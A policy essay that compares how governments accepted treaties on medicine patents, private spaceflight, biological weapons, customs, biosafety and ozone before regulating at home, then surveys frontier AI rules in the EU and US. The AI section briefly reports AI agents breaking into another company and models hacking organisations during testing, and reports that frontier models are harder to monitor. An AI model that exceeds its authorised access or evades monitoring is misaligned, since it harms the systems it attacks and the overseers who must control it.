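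## When did governments bind themselves before regulating at home?

The ozone and bribery treaties both began with a government that already had a national rule and wanted other countries to adopt a similar one. Governments have also signed treaties on the basis of much less experience. Many developing countries that granted no patents on medicines promised at the WTO to start granting them. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states accepted responsibility for private spaceflight when very little of it existed. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons, although few if any had a law that made it a crime for a private person to build one.

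### Were developing countries new to patents?

A patent on a medicine lets its owner stop others from making or selling it, usually for 20 years. The main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, let each member decide which kinds of invention to exclude from patenting, and many countries excluded medicines, according to *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), a brief from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, ended governments' freedom to refuse patents on medicines.

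Most of these countries granted patents on machines and electronics but deliberately excluded medicines, because they expected the cost to patients to outweigh the benefits. India had inherited a patent law from British rule that covered medicines, but its parliament removed almost all of that protection in 1970. Watal (2025), who negotiated for India, describes in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* how a large industry making copies of foreign medicines grew up afterwards. Watal credits this growth equally to the 1970 change and to a policy that required foreign drug companies to manufacture in India from the basic ingredients.

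India therefore had a fairly good idea of what patents on medicines would mean, and resisted TRIPS because it preferred its own rule. Governments signed TRIPS without experience only in the narrow sense that they had not recently applied the rule they were accepting.

Inexperience affected how well developing countries negotiated. When trade ministers launched the Uruguay Round in 1986, most of these countries thought the talks on intellectual property would be about counterfeit goods. The Indian government began to analyse the subject seriously only in May 1989. By then, industry associations in the United States, Europe and Japan had written a legal text very close to the final agreement. Fourteen developing countries submitted their own text in May 1990, with help from UNCTAD. It was more general, and Watal says they did not defend it very effectively once the discussion became technical.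 African countries other than South Africa had small delegations and cared more about market access for their exports.

### Exchange or pressure?

TRIPS was going to move money from poor countries to rich ones, at least at first. Bradford notes that in 2000 people and companies from developed countries held 93 per cent of all patents granted to foreigners. In return for accepting TRIPS, developing countries got lower tariffs on farm goods and textiles and cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies. The South Centre says they agreed to negotiate only after developed countries made clear that they would otherwise make no concessions on agriculture and textiles. The gains came slowly. UNCTAD points out that developed countries had ten years to remove their textile quotas and could leave almost half of the trade until the last day.

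The United States began applying pressure before the talks ended. It could withdraw the low tariffs it offered developing countries under its Generalized System of Preferences, or impose sanctions under Section 301 of its 1974 Trade Act. In 1989 it put India on a list of countries with weak intellectual property protection, and India has been on it ever since. TRIPS offered some relief, because members would have to take complaints to the WTO instead of punishing one another unilaterally.

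The form of the final deal added to the pressure. In earlier trade rounds, governments could sign the agreements they liked and ignore the rest, but the Uruguay Round ended in a "single undertaking" that they had to accept or reject as a whole. The United States and the EU then withdrew from the old GATT, ending their trade obligations to any country that did not accept the new package.

Suppose a country's existing trade rights are worth 10. Signing TRIPS would take away 4 and bring in 2 through new access for its farm goods and textiles, leaving it with 8. If it could refuse and keep its old rights, it would do so, because it would still have 10. But once its main trading partners cancel those rights, refusing leaves it with, say, 3, so it signs even though it ends up worse off than before the round began. If the new market access were worth 5 instead of 2, it would have signed without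 any pressure.

We don't know which version describes most developing countries, because they all received the offer and the threat together. Bradford thinks they had little choice, and Watal's account contains some direct evidence for this. By 1990 India could see that it would have to concede patents on medicines, so it tried to protect compulsory licensing, under which a government allows someone other than the owner to make a patented product. It looked for allies among Commonwealth countries with similar laws, but the alliance quickly collapsed under pressure from the United States and others. Governments in South East Asia and Latin America were also wary of angering the United States.

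India had more success with drafting. The United States wanted to permit compulsory licences only on very restrictive grounds. India proposed a single article that set the same conditions for compulsory licences and for governments' own use of patented inventions. The EU, Canada and Japan supported this approach, which isolated the United States. A country with little bargaining power could still change the text, but it needed a negotiator who knew the subject well.

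### How long could they wait?

Developing countries also got time to comply with TRIPS. The agreement sets several deadlines, and the WTO has repeatedly extended those for the least-developed countries (LDCs), a group the United Nations lists as the poorest.

| Who, and for what | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, most provisions | January 2000 | None |
| Developing countries, patents in fields they had excluded | January 2005 | None |
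| LDCs, most provisions | January 2006 | July 2013, July 2021, July 2034 |
| LDCs, patents on medicines | January 2006 | January 2016, January 2033 |

A 2006 WTO fact sheet lists thirteen members, including India, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, that had reported granting no patents on medicines and could wait until 2005 to start. But from January 1995 they had to accept patent applications for medicines and keep them in a "mailbox" until they were ready to examine them. If such a medicine went on sale before then, the applicant could be entitled to exclusive marketing rights for up to five years.

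India struggled to set up even the mailbox. Its government created one by temporary decree at the end of 1994, but the decree lapsed after a few months and parliament did not pass the bill to replace it. The government told its patent offices to keep accepting applications anyway. The United States complained, and in 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body held that these instructions were not a sound enough legal basis for the mailbox. India changed its law in 1999 and began granting patents on medicines in 2005. Brazil had begun granting them in 1997, well before it had to.

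The LDCs won more time to implement TRIPS, but never as much as they wanted. In 2005 they received seven and a half more years, half of what they had requested (Gerhardsen, 2005, *LDCs Agree To Shorter Extension For TRIPS Implementation*). In exchange, they promised not to weaken the intellectual property protection they already had. In 2020 they asked for an exemption that would last for as long as a country remained on the LDC list and for 12 years afterwards, according to the campaign group Third World Network. The UN's *WTO members agree to extend TRIPS transition period for LDCs* (2021) reports that they received a single extension to 2034. A country that leaves the list before then loses the exemption.

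Bangladesh, for example, has a large drug industry that can legally copy medicines still under patent elsewhere. It was due to leave the list of least developed countries in November 2026, but on 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly postponed this by three years, according to *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). The country's drug makers were among the businesses that wanted more time. If Bangladesh leaves in 2029, it will have been a WTO member for almost 35 years before it has to grant patents on medicines.

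### What did TRIPS cost and change?

A government that carries out TRIPS has to pay for patent examiners, judges and customs officers, and its patients may pay more for medicines. In 1999 the economists Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated that administering three WTO agreements, on customs valuation, food and plant safety, and intellectual property, would cost about $150 million per country. The estimate is rough because it is based on the cost of World Bank projects, and it does not separate out patents. Under TRIPS Article 67, rich countries promised to help with money and training, but only on terms agreed by both sides.

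The effect on prices could be much larger. *How to keep cancer drugs affordable after LDC graduation*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, compares a local copy of the lung cancer drug osimertinib, at 9,900 to 16,500 taka a month, with the original, which costs over 700,000 taka in Canada. It predicts that patents would raise the cost of such local medicines by 20 to 50 per cent. But in its own example the price of the local copy rises from 10,000 taka to at least 35,000, an increase of 250 per cent, so both estimates are doubtful.

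India's experience was milder than its politicians had feared. Watal reports relatively little controversy over medicine prices in the 30 years since companies began filing applications there. One reason is that TRIPS does not define an invention, so India could adopt the rule it had opposed and still keep part of its old policy. It refuses patents on small changes to known medicines unless they work significantly better.

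Enforcement against poor countries was also lighter than many people expected. The WTO (2015) counted 34 disputes that had cited TRIPS by then, 26 of them against developed economies. But the threat of a dispute may have led some governments to comply, and the United States has continued to press India bilaterally for stronger patents.

### A duty with almost nobody to bear it

Space law began with a disagreement about whether private companies should operate in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should carry out space activities. That year the American telephone company AT&T paid to launch Telstar, a communications satellite, and Congress set up a private satellite corporation called Comsat, so the United States could hardly accept the Soviet proposal. The two sides compromised in a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963, and the compromise became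 Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Companies could operate in space, but a state would have to authorize and supervise them and take responsibility for what they did.

Accepting this duty placed almost no immediate burden on governments. A government with no space companies would have to act only if one appeared. The few American companies involved already needed a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Comsat was subject to its own statute. No launch industry existed to complain or ask for better terms. Oran Young's argument that uncertainty can make bargaining easier seems to apply here, because nobody knew which countries would have large private space industries fifty years later.

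Article VI makes a state responsible for what private persons do in space on their own account, which international law does not usually do elsewhere. A government therefore cannot excuse a breach of the treaty by saying that a company acted without its knowledge. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, or from whose territory someone launches it, is also liable for damage the object causes to other states. Under the stricter Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay if a satellite falls on a house abroad, even if nobody was at fault.

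The treaty left much else open. Article VI places the duty on the "appropriate" state, but the treaty does not define that word. If a company has its headquarters in one country, buys a launch in a second and controls its satellite from a third, any of the three could claim to be the appropriate state or say that one of the others is. The treaty also does not specify what a licence should require, how often a government should check on a satellite in orbit, or when national rules must be in place.

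In 2018, the FCC refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, launch four satellites so small that it doubted anyone could track them reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket anyway. The United States enforced its supervision of the company only after the satellites were in orbit, when the FCC reached a settlement in which Swarm paid $900,000.

### When did national space laws arrive?

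Norway passed a very short law in 1969 that required permission for launches, and Sweden followed in 1982. The United States acted when a company needed approval for a launch. In September 1982 Space Services, a small firm in Texas, launched the first privately funded American rocket to reach space. No agency was in charge of licensing private launches, so the firm had to get approvals from several, including the State Department, which treated the launch as an arms export. Two years after the launch, and 17 years after the Outer Space Treaty, the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing.

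Britain passed a space law in 1986, France in 2008, Japan in 2016 and Italy in 2025. France's delay is surprising because its Ariane rockets had been carrying commercial satellites since the early 1980s. But the French state had a large stake in the rocket business and could control it through its space agency and contracts. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty calls for authorization and supervision, which a government can provide without a statute.

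More than 110 states are parties to the treaty, and many of them still have no general space law. This is not necessarily a breach, since a state with no space companies has nobody to authorize. It becomes a problem if a company starts operating before the state has passed a law. Even the United States had gaps in its law for decades. It licensed launches, radio signals and photography of the Earth from orbit, but no agency had clear authority over newer activities such as repairing satellites or mining asteroids.

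The treaty probably still had some effect on the laws that governments did write. It gave them a reason to require licensing and insurance, because they would have to pay for a company's accidents abroad. But the timing suggests that they wrote these laws because they had, or wanted, an industry.

### A ban that nobody could check

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. His reasons were partly military. Germs are slow and hard to control, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction was likely to be more useful to its poorer enemies. The army destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

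The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody had discovered in 1972, and it can allow a vaccine laboratory to hold anthrax that would be illegal in a weapons programme.

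The Biological Weapons Convention was a shallow commitment for the United States in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it required little change in behavior, because the country had already given up its biological weapons. Most other signatories had none to give up. It would have been a deep commitment for the Soviet Union.

The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspections, and inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States and its allies accepted this because they did not think they were losing much, since nuclear weapons would still deter a state that cheated from attacking.

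The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, although it was one of the treaty's three custodians, with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise and developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

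In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. President Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992, so it took 13 years to establish that there was a violation, even with dozens of deaths as evidence. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

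The convention also had little immediate effect on American criminal law. Article IV requires each party to take any measures needed to prohibit and prevent these weapons within its territory. Britain passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before it ratified. The United States ratified in 1975 but passed a criminal statute, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, only after concern about terrorism had grown. President Bush signed it in May 1990. For the 15 years in between, no federal law specifically made it a crime for a private citizen to make biological weapons, although the convention barred the government from making them.

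### What did the three treaties have in common?

The three treaties differ on almost everything that could explain why governments accepted them.

| | Patents on medicines | Private spaceflight | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at signature | High for countries whose firms copied medicines, but years away | Close to zero | Low, except for states with a weapons programme |
| Private actors affected | Many drug companies, and their patients | A handful | Few by the ban, many if there were inspections |
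| Precision | High on patent rights, low on what counts as an invention | Low | Clear about purpose, without limits on quantities |
| Verification | Members report their laws and can bring disputes | No routine checks on supervision | None |
| Compensation | Market access, delay and technical help | None, and none needed | A promise to share peaceful biology |

Inexperienced governments accepted TRIPS even though it was demanding and specific, and they did not insist on compensation for any of the three treaties. But the immediate burden was limited in each case. Developing countries could postpone complying with TRIPS, and the other two treaties required little of most states when they signed.

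Joining the Biological Weapons Convention required no spending, and the Soviet Union could do it as easily as Sweden. The other parties therefore learned very little about a government's intentions from its signature.

### What did governments give up by signing early?

By accepting TRIPS, developing countries gave up the choice of when to introduce patents on medicines. Japan allowed them only from 1976 and Italy from 1978, when both already had substantial drug industries. India built its industry before its TRIPS deadline in 2005. A country starting now can't build one before granting patents unless it is on the UN's list of least developed countries. Stronger patents might serve it better by attracting foreign companies or encouraging research, but it can no longer test this by delaying them.

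In 1967, states accepted responsibility for their companies' activities in space. The commitment mattered little then because hardly any companies operated there. It matters more now that private firms operate thousands of satellites, and a government that never set up a regulator could have to pay for an accident it had no way to prevent.

The states that wanted inspections for biological weapons gave up their bargaining power, because once the Soviet Union had joined the treaty, they had nothing left to offer it in return for letting inspectors in. The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, but many never sent them. In the 1990s they negotiated a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and might expose defence research and companies' secrets. By then the biotechnology industry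 had also grown large. A treaty with inspections might have been easier to get in 1972, when fewer companies would have objected, although the Soviet Union might well have refused to sign it.

It is harder to say that the parties should have waited. Without the convention, Yeltsin would have had no treaty to promise to obey, and other governments might have started programmes of their own, though we can't know whether they would have.

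TRIPS led to domestic regulation most reliably. India and Brazil both changed their laws, India partly because it had lost a case. TRIPS set deadlines, and foreign drug companies watched for governments that missed them. The space and biological weapons treaties set no deadline for national laws and created no body to review them. Some governments still legislated promptly, as Norway did on space and Britain did on biological weapons. The United States had helped to write both treaties, but it did not legislate on space until a rocket company in Texas needed a licence, or on biological weapons until terrorism had become a worry at home.

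## How do treaties admit states that have no regulator?

TRIPS gave developing countries extra time, but the deadlines applied whether or not they received help to comply. Negotiators of other treaties have gone further by letting each state write its own timetable, making obligations conditional on outside help, shifting costs to exporters, or postponing the difficult rules. Treaties with these provisions have attracted nearly every country but have been less successful at getting governments to regulate.

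### A timetable that each country writes for itself

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement came out of the same group of subjects as the competition proposal that was dropped after Cancún. Ministers adopted the agreement in Bali in December 2013, and it entered into force in February 2017. Members promise to publish their import rules, release goods faster, ease the passage of goods in transit and cooperate on customs. The Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement* describes it as the first agreement that all members concluded at the WTO. (The Facility is the WTO office that helps poorer members find aid.)

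Rich countries had to apply the whole of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement at once. Every other member sorts the provisions into three categories without needing anyone else's approval. The second part of the agreement, which the WTO reproduces in *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, sets the timetable.

| Category | When the duty applies | Deadline for a developing country | Deadline for a least-developed country |
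|---|---|---|---|
| A | Immediately | Apply at entry into force | Apply within 1 year |
| B | On a later date the state chooses | Fix the date within 1 year | Fix the date within 3 years |
| C | On a later date, after the state has received help to build capacity | Fix the date within 2½ years | Fix the date within 5½ years |

Suppose a least-developed country has put advance rulings in Category C, with a deadline of December 2026. (An advance ruling tells an importer, before goods arrive, how customs will classify them.) If the country won't be ready, it can notify the WTO's committee at least 90 days ahead and take up to three more years without permission. For a longer or second extension it has to ask, and the committee must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

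If the committee refuses and the country still lacks the capacity, it can declare itself unable to comply. Five independent experts then examine the claim, and other members cannot bring a dispute over it in the meantime. Once the country starts issuing rulings, other members must wait eight years before they can challenge them at the WTO. If it starts in December 2029, the wait ends in December 2037, 24 years after Bali.

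However, a government that misses the deadline for naming a date and doesn't ask for more time must apply the provision within a year.

Donors promised much less. They "agree to facilitate" help on mutually agreed terms, a commitment that would be hard to enforce against any of them. But a poor country's implementation "will not be required until implementation capacity has been acquired", so a donor that wants its exporters to benefit has some reason to pay.

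### Did the design make the difference?

Tonga ratified the trade facilitation agreement in January 2026, bringing the total to 162 of 166 members, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. By then, developing and least-developed members had committed to apply 83.7 per cent of the provisions. The commitment rate for all members was 87.4 per cent in that report and 89 per cent in Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*.

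These averages hide long delays. About a third of all Category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030, and one member's dates in the WTO's database run to December 2040. The WTO also calculates the rates only from members' notifications. The rates show which commitments have fallen due, but not how goods are handled at the border.

Low stakes probably explain much of the agreement's success. Nearly every state already had a customs service, and the old GATT already had rules on transit, fees and publication. Few members were starting from nothing, whereas many would have been with competition law. A country that clears goods faster also helps its own traders, even if no other country does the same. Some governments evidently wanted the reforms anyway, since 23 members had applied around 160 measures ahead of schedule.

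The competition proposal also offered transition periods, exemptions and technical help, and governments still refused to negotiate. Flexibility was therefore not enough to make them accept an unpopular subject. But the comparison is imperfect, because the competition draft had nothing as strong as Category C. The General Council's decision of August 2004, which launched the customs talks, already included the principle that duties would depend on capacity. Governments accepted the subject and the flexible design together, so we can't know whether they would have accepted the subject alone.

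The extension requests are better evidence that the design mattered. Members had made 364 by early 2026, and three-quarters concerned Category C. Under fixed deadlines, many of these governments would have been in breach, and some might never have ratified. It is plausible that low stakes got the talks started and that the categories then made it safe for weak administrations to join.

Much still depends on where donors choose to spend. eTrade for all, a partnership of development organisations, credits the Facility with helping 46 developing members, including 18 least-developed ones, to secure assistance. But World Trade Scanner reported in *WTO Members Begin Preparations for 2026 Trade Facilitation Review* that the Facility recommended correcting geographic imbalances, based on its survey of the gaps.

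Flexibility did not protect the agreement from unrelated disputes either. From July to November 2014, India blocked a legal step towards the agreement's entry into force because of a disagreement over the rules for public food stocks.

### Biosafety: a procedure first and a law later

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000, covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. By 2020 it had 173 parties, including the EU (Africa Science News, *International biosafety treaty marks its twentieth anniversary*, 2020).

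The Cartagena Protocol's main procedure is advance informed agreement, which applies before the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the environment.

1. The exporter notifies the importing country's national authority in writing and describes the organism.
2. The authority acknowledges the notification within 90 days.
3. Someone assesses the risks. The importing country can require the exporter to do this and to bear the cost.
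4. Within 270 days of the notification, the authority approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. If it fails to answer, the exporter may not treat its silence as consent.

Crops for food, animal feed or processing follow a simpler procedure. A government that approves one for domestic use posts the decision on the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online register where parties also publish their laws and risk assessments. A developing country with no law on such crops can declare there that it will decide whether to allow the first import of each one after a risk assessment.

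These rules let a government without laboratories or a biosafety statute use information and money from the exporter. But the government still needs a regulator to receive the notification and judge whether the exporter's assessment is sound. Article 2 of the protocol therefore requires every party to take the necessary legal and administrative measures, and the protocol has no equivalent of Category C that would let a party postpone this duty.

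The United Nations Environment Programme ran a project to help governments catch up by drafting their national frameworks. The money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parent treaty, reported in 2012 that more than 120 countries had received help with their initial drafts.

### How many drafts became working law?

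About half of the parties that reported on their laws had a complete set by 2020. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 120 drafts became working law, but the parties' reports give a rough idea. In the second round of reports, mostly submitted by the end of 2011, 52 of 143 parties (36 per cent) had a domestic framework fully in place and another 56 had one partly in place (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2021).

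By January 2020 the share with full measures was 55 per cent, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 36 per cent, because the 2020 analysis includes only parties that had answered both times. Among these parties, the number with full measures rose from 44 to 51 in roughly eight years.

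Every Western European party in the comparison had full measures, as did 81 per cent of parties in Central and Eastern Europe, 63 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, 30 per cent in Africa and 8 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. The last two figures are probably a better guide to what the drafting project achieved, because most Western European governments already had biosafety laws.

A government that has passed a statute also gains little experience in applying it if no cases arise. In the latest reporting period, only 19 parties said they had received a notification about releasing a modified organism into the environment, and 15 had made a decision on one. Although 94 per cent of parties had permanent biosafety staff, only 47 per cent thought they had enough.

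The shortfall persisted in June 2026, when the protocol's compliance committee observed "only limited progress" on the duty to legislate (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol*, 2026). The committee was following 18 countries' plans to pass a law, and six other governments had repeatedly ignored requests to write such a plan. Seven parties said they had partial measures but had published either nothing or only the framework from the drafting project.

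Money was part of the problem, but the committee also recognised that the technical staff who can draft a law cannot make a parliament pass it. Neither can foreign experts. Parties complied far better with the duty to report: 135 of them, or 78 per cent, had submitted their latest national report, some with international funding. A ministry can usually write a report without asking parliament to change anything.

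The protocol also attracted mostly countries that import modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which are among the largest exporters, never became parties. Exporting countries were well able to regulate the crops, but they also had an industry to protect.

### Ozone: ten more years, and somebody else's money

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay compliance by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. China and India, the two largest developing countries, stayed out at first despite this offer. Under the eventual schedule, rich countries had to stop producing and using CFCs for most purposes by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

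At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund. It began with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised to raise this to $240 million if more large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both also faced the threat of trade restrictions, so the money may not have been decisive, but the timing suggests that a delay without money was not enough.

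The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost a country bears because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway and CFC-free equipment costs $2.5 million, the fund covers the $500,000 difference. Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on the committee that approves projects, and neither group can outvote the other.

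Donors have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991. For 2024 to 2026 the parties set a budget of $965 million, the largest so far, partly because the treaty now also covers chemicals that warm the climate. Some of the fund's money pays for national ozone units in more than 140 countries. These small government offices collect data, license imports and train customs officers. Nothing in the Cartagena Protocol comes as close to paying a country to set up and run a regulator.

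The London changes to the treaty also linked developing countries' duties to the help they were promised. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the other parties that it can't comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties must then meet to consider the matter before they can start non-compliance proceedings against it. The customs agreement later used much the same idea.

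Delay harms other countries more under an ozone treaty than under a customs treaty. When a country postpones customs reform, its own traders bear much of the cost, but postponing the end of CFCs damaged the ozone layer for everyone and let the country's factories keep selling a product that competitors elsewhere had to abandon. In the 1990s, smugglers exploited the different phase-out dates to bring cheap CFCs into the United States and Europe.

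Money did not guarantee compliance either. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. Atmospheric measurements published in 2018 and 2019 showed that emissions of one CFC had risen unexpectedly after 2012 and that a large part of the rise came from eastern China. China then stepped up enforcement, and the emissions fell. Scientists discovered the problem because CFCs stay in the air for decades and stations around the world can measure them.

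### Sign now, settle the rules later

Under a framework convention, states first agree on general aims, research and regular meetings, and later negotiate detailed duties in protocols that each state can accept or refuse. Joining the first stage places almost no burden on a government with no regulator, and it can learn from the meetings.

The length of the second stage varies widely. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the ozone convention, and the Cartagena Protocol came eight years after its parent convention. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992 and adopted its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol entered into force only in 2005. The United States ratified the convention but never the protocol. In Downs and colleagues' terms, a framework is shallow, so wide membership is weak evidence that governments will accept the deeper rules that may follow.

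Review clauses address the opposite worry, that a treaty will fix the wrong rules too early. The parties to the Montreal Protocol must reassess its controls at least every four years. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can then tighten the reduction schedule for a chemical already on the list. The new schedule binds even the countries that voted against it, without new ratification. This allowed the parties to start with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and later move to a complete phase-out, but it also meant that governments joined without knowing how strict the limits would become.

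The Cartagena Protocol requires an evaluation at least every five years, but these evaluations have less effect on what parties do. In a Convention on Biological Diversity decision, the parties noted the gaps in national measures "with grave concern" and urged the governments responsible to fill them.

A right to withdraw can also reassure a government that doesn't know what a treaty will cost, although it makes the government's promise less useful to everyone else. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its emissions rose. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice, and its withdrawal took effect before the other parties could hold it to its target. The government said that complying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

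After two years as a member, a party can leave the Cartagena Protocol on a year's notice. A member that has accepted the customs agreement can leave it only by quitting the WTO. A government that wants faster customs but can't yet provide them needs time and money more than an exit. For a government that doesn't yet know whether it wants the rule at all, Category C is a poor substitute for an exit, because it can delay the duty for decades but can't cancel it.

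## Which governments regulate frontier AI at home?

The European Union has the most complete binding rules for frontier AI, but it could not enforce them until August 2026, and most of the leading developers are based elsewhere. The United States hosts many of those developers and has no federal law on the models they build. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, mainly to control the content produced by services offered to the public.

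### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it for regulators and business customers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since August 2025.

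Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission counts chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks.

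A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

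Signing gives a company limited protection because it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that only a harmonised European standard does. The EU had no such standard for general-purpose models by July 2026.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order companies to fix problems and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also shut a company out of the EU market, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7. The Commission added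 38 people to the AI Office to do this work.

The AI Office began by formally requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

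Two serious incidents became public shortly before the AI Office's powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report from October that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. The Act's duties generally depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, so it is unclear whether they cover an accident during testing.

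According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more details about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

No fine or corrective order seems to have followed by early December. An open letter that Uuk describes was still urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

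Four months is a short time to investigate and fine a large company. The Commission may also have political reasons to be careful. When it announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The EU has a legal duty in place and an authority to enforce it, but it has only begun to build an enforcement record.

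It is unclear how far the EU's rules change what developers do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe, so other countries gain little. The other is that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second argument is right, American developers that signed the code already have some practical experience of binding rules, even though their federal government has no such experience.

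### An accord in Washington, laws in the states

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new legal requirement, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

The accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

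Outside auditing could make the accord more useful than a promise to be careful. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the government does not appoint a common auditor and the accord does not specify a testing method, so two companies could pass audits that used very different tests. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, which may reduce these differences. For now the code is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

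California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

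Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, so California can penalize a company for breaking its commitments but does little to make them strict. The EU specifies more of what a framework must contain. Its systemic-risk rules also apply at a lower level of training compute, so they would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would not count as a frontier model in California.

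As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. New York's RAISE Act will impose duties broadly similar to SB 53's on large developers from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. American states therefore have some experience with published frameworks and incident reports, but almost none with compulsory audits of frontier developers.

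### Will federal law replace the state laws?

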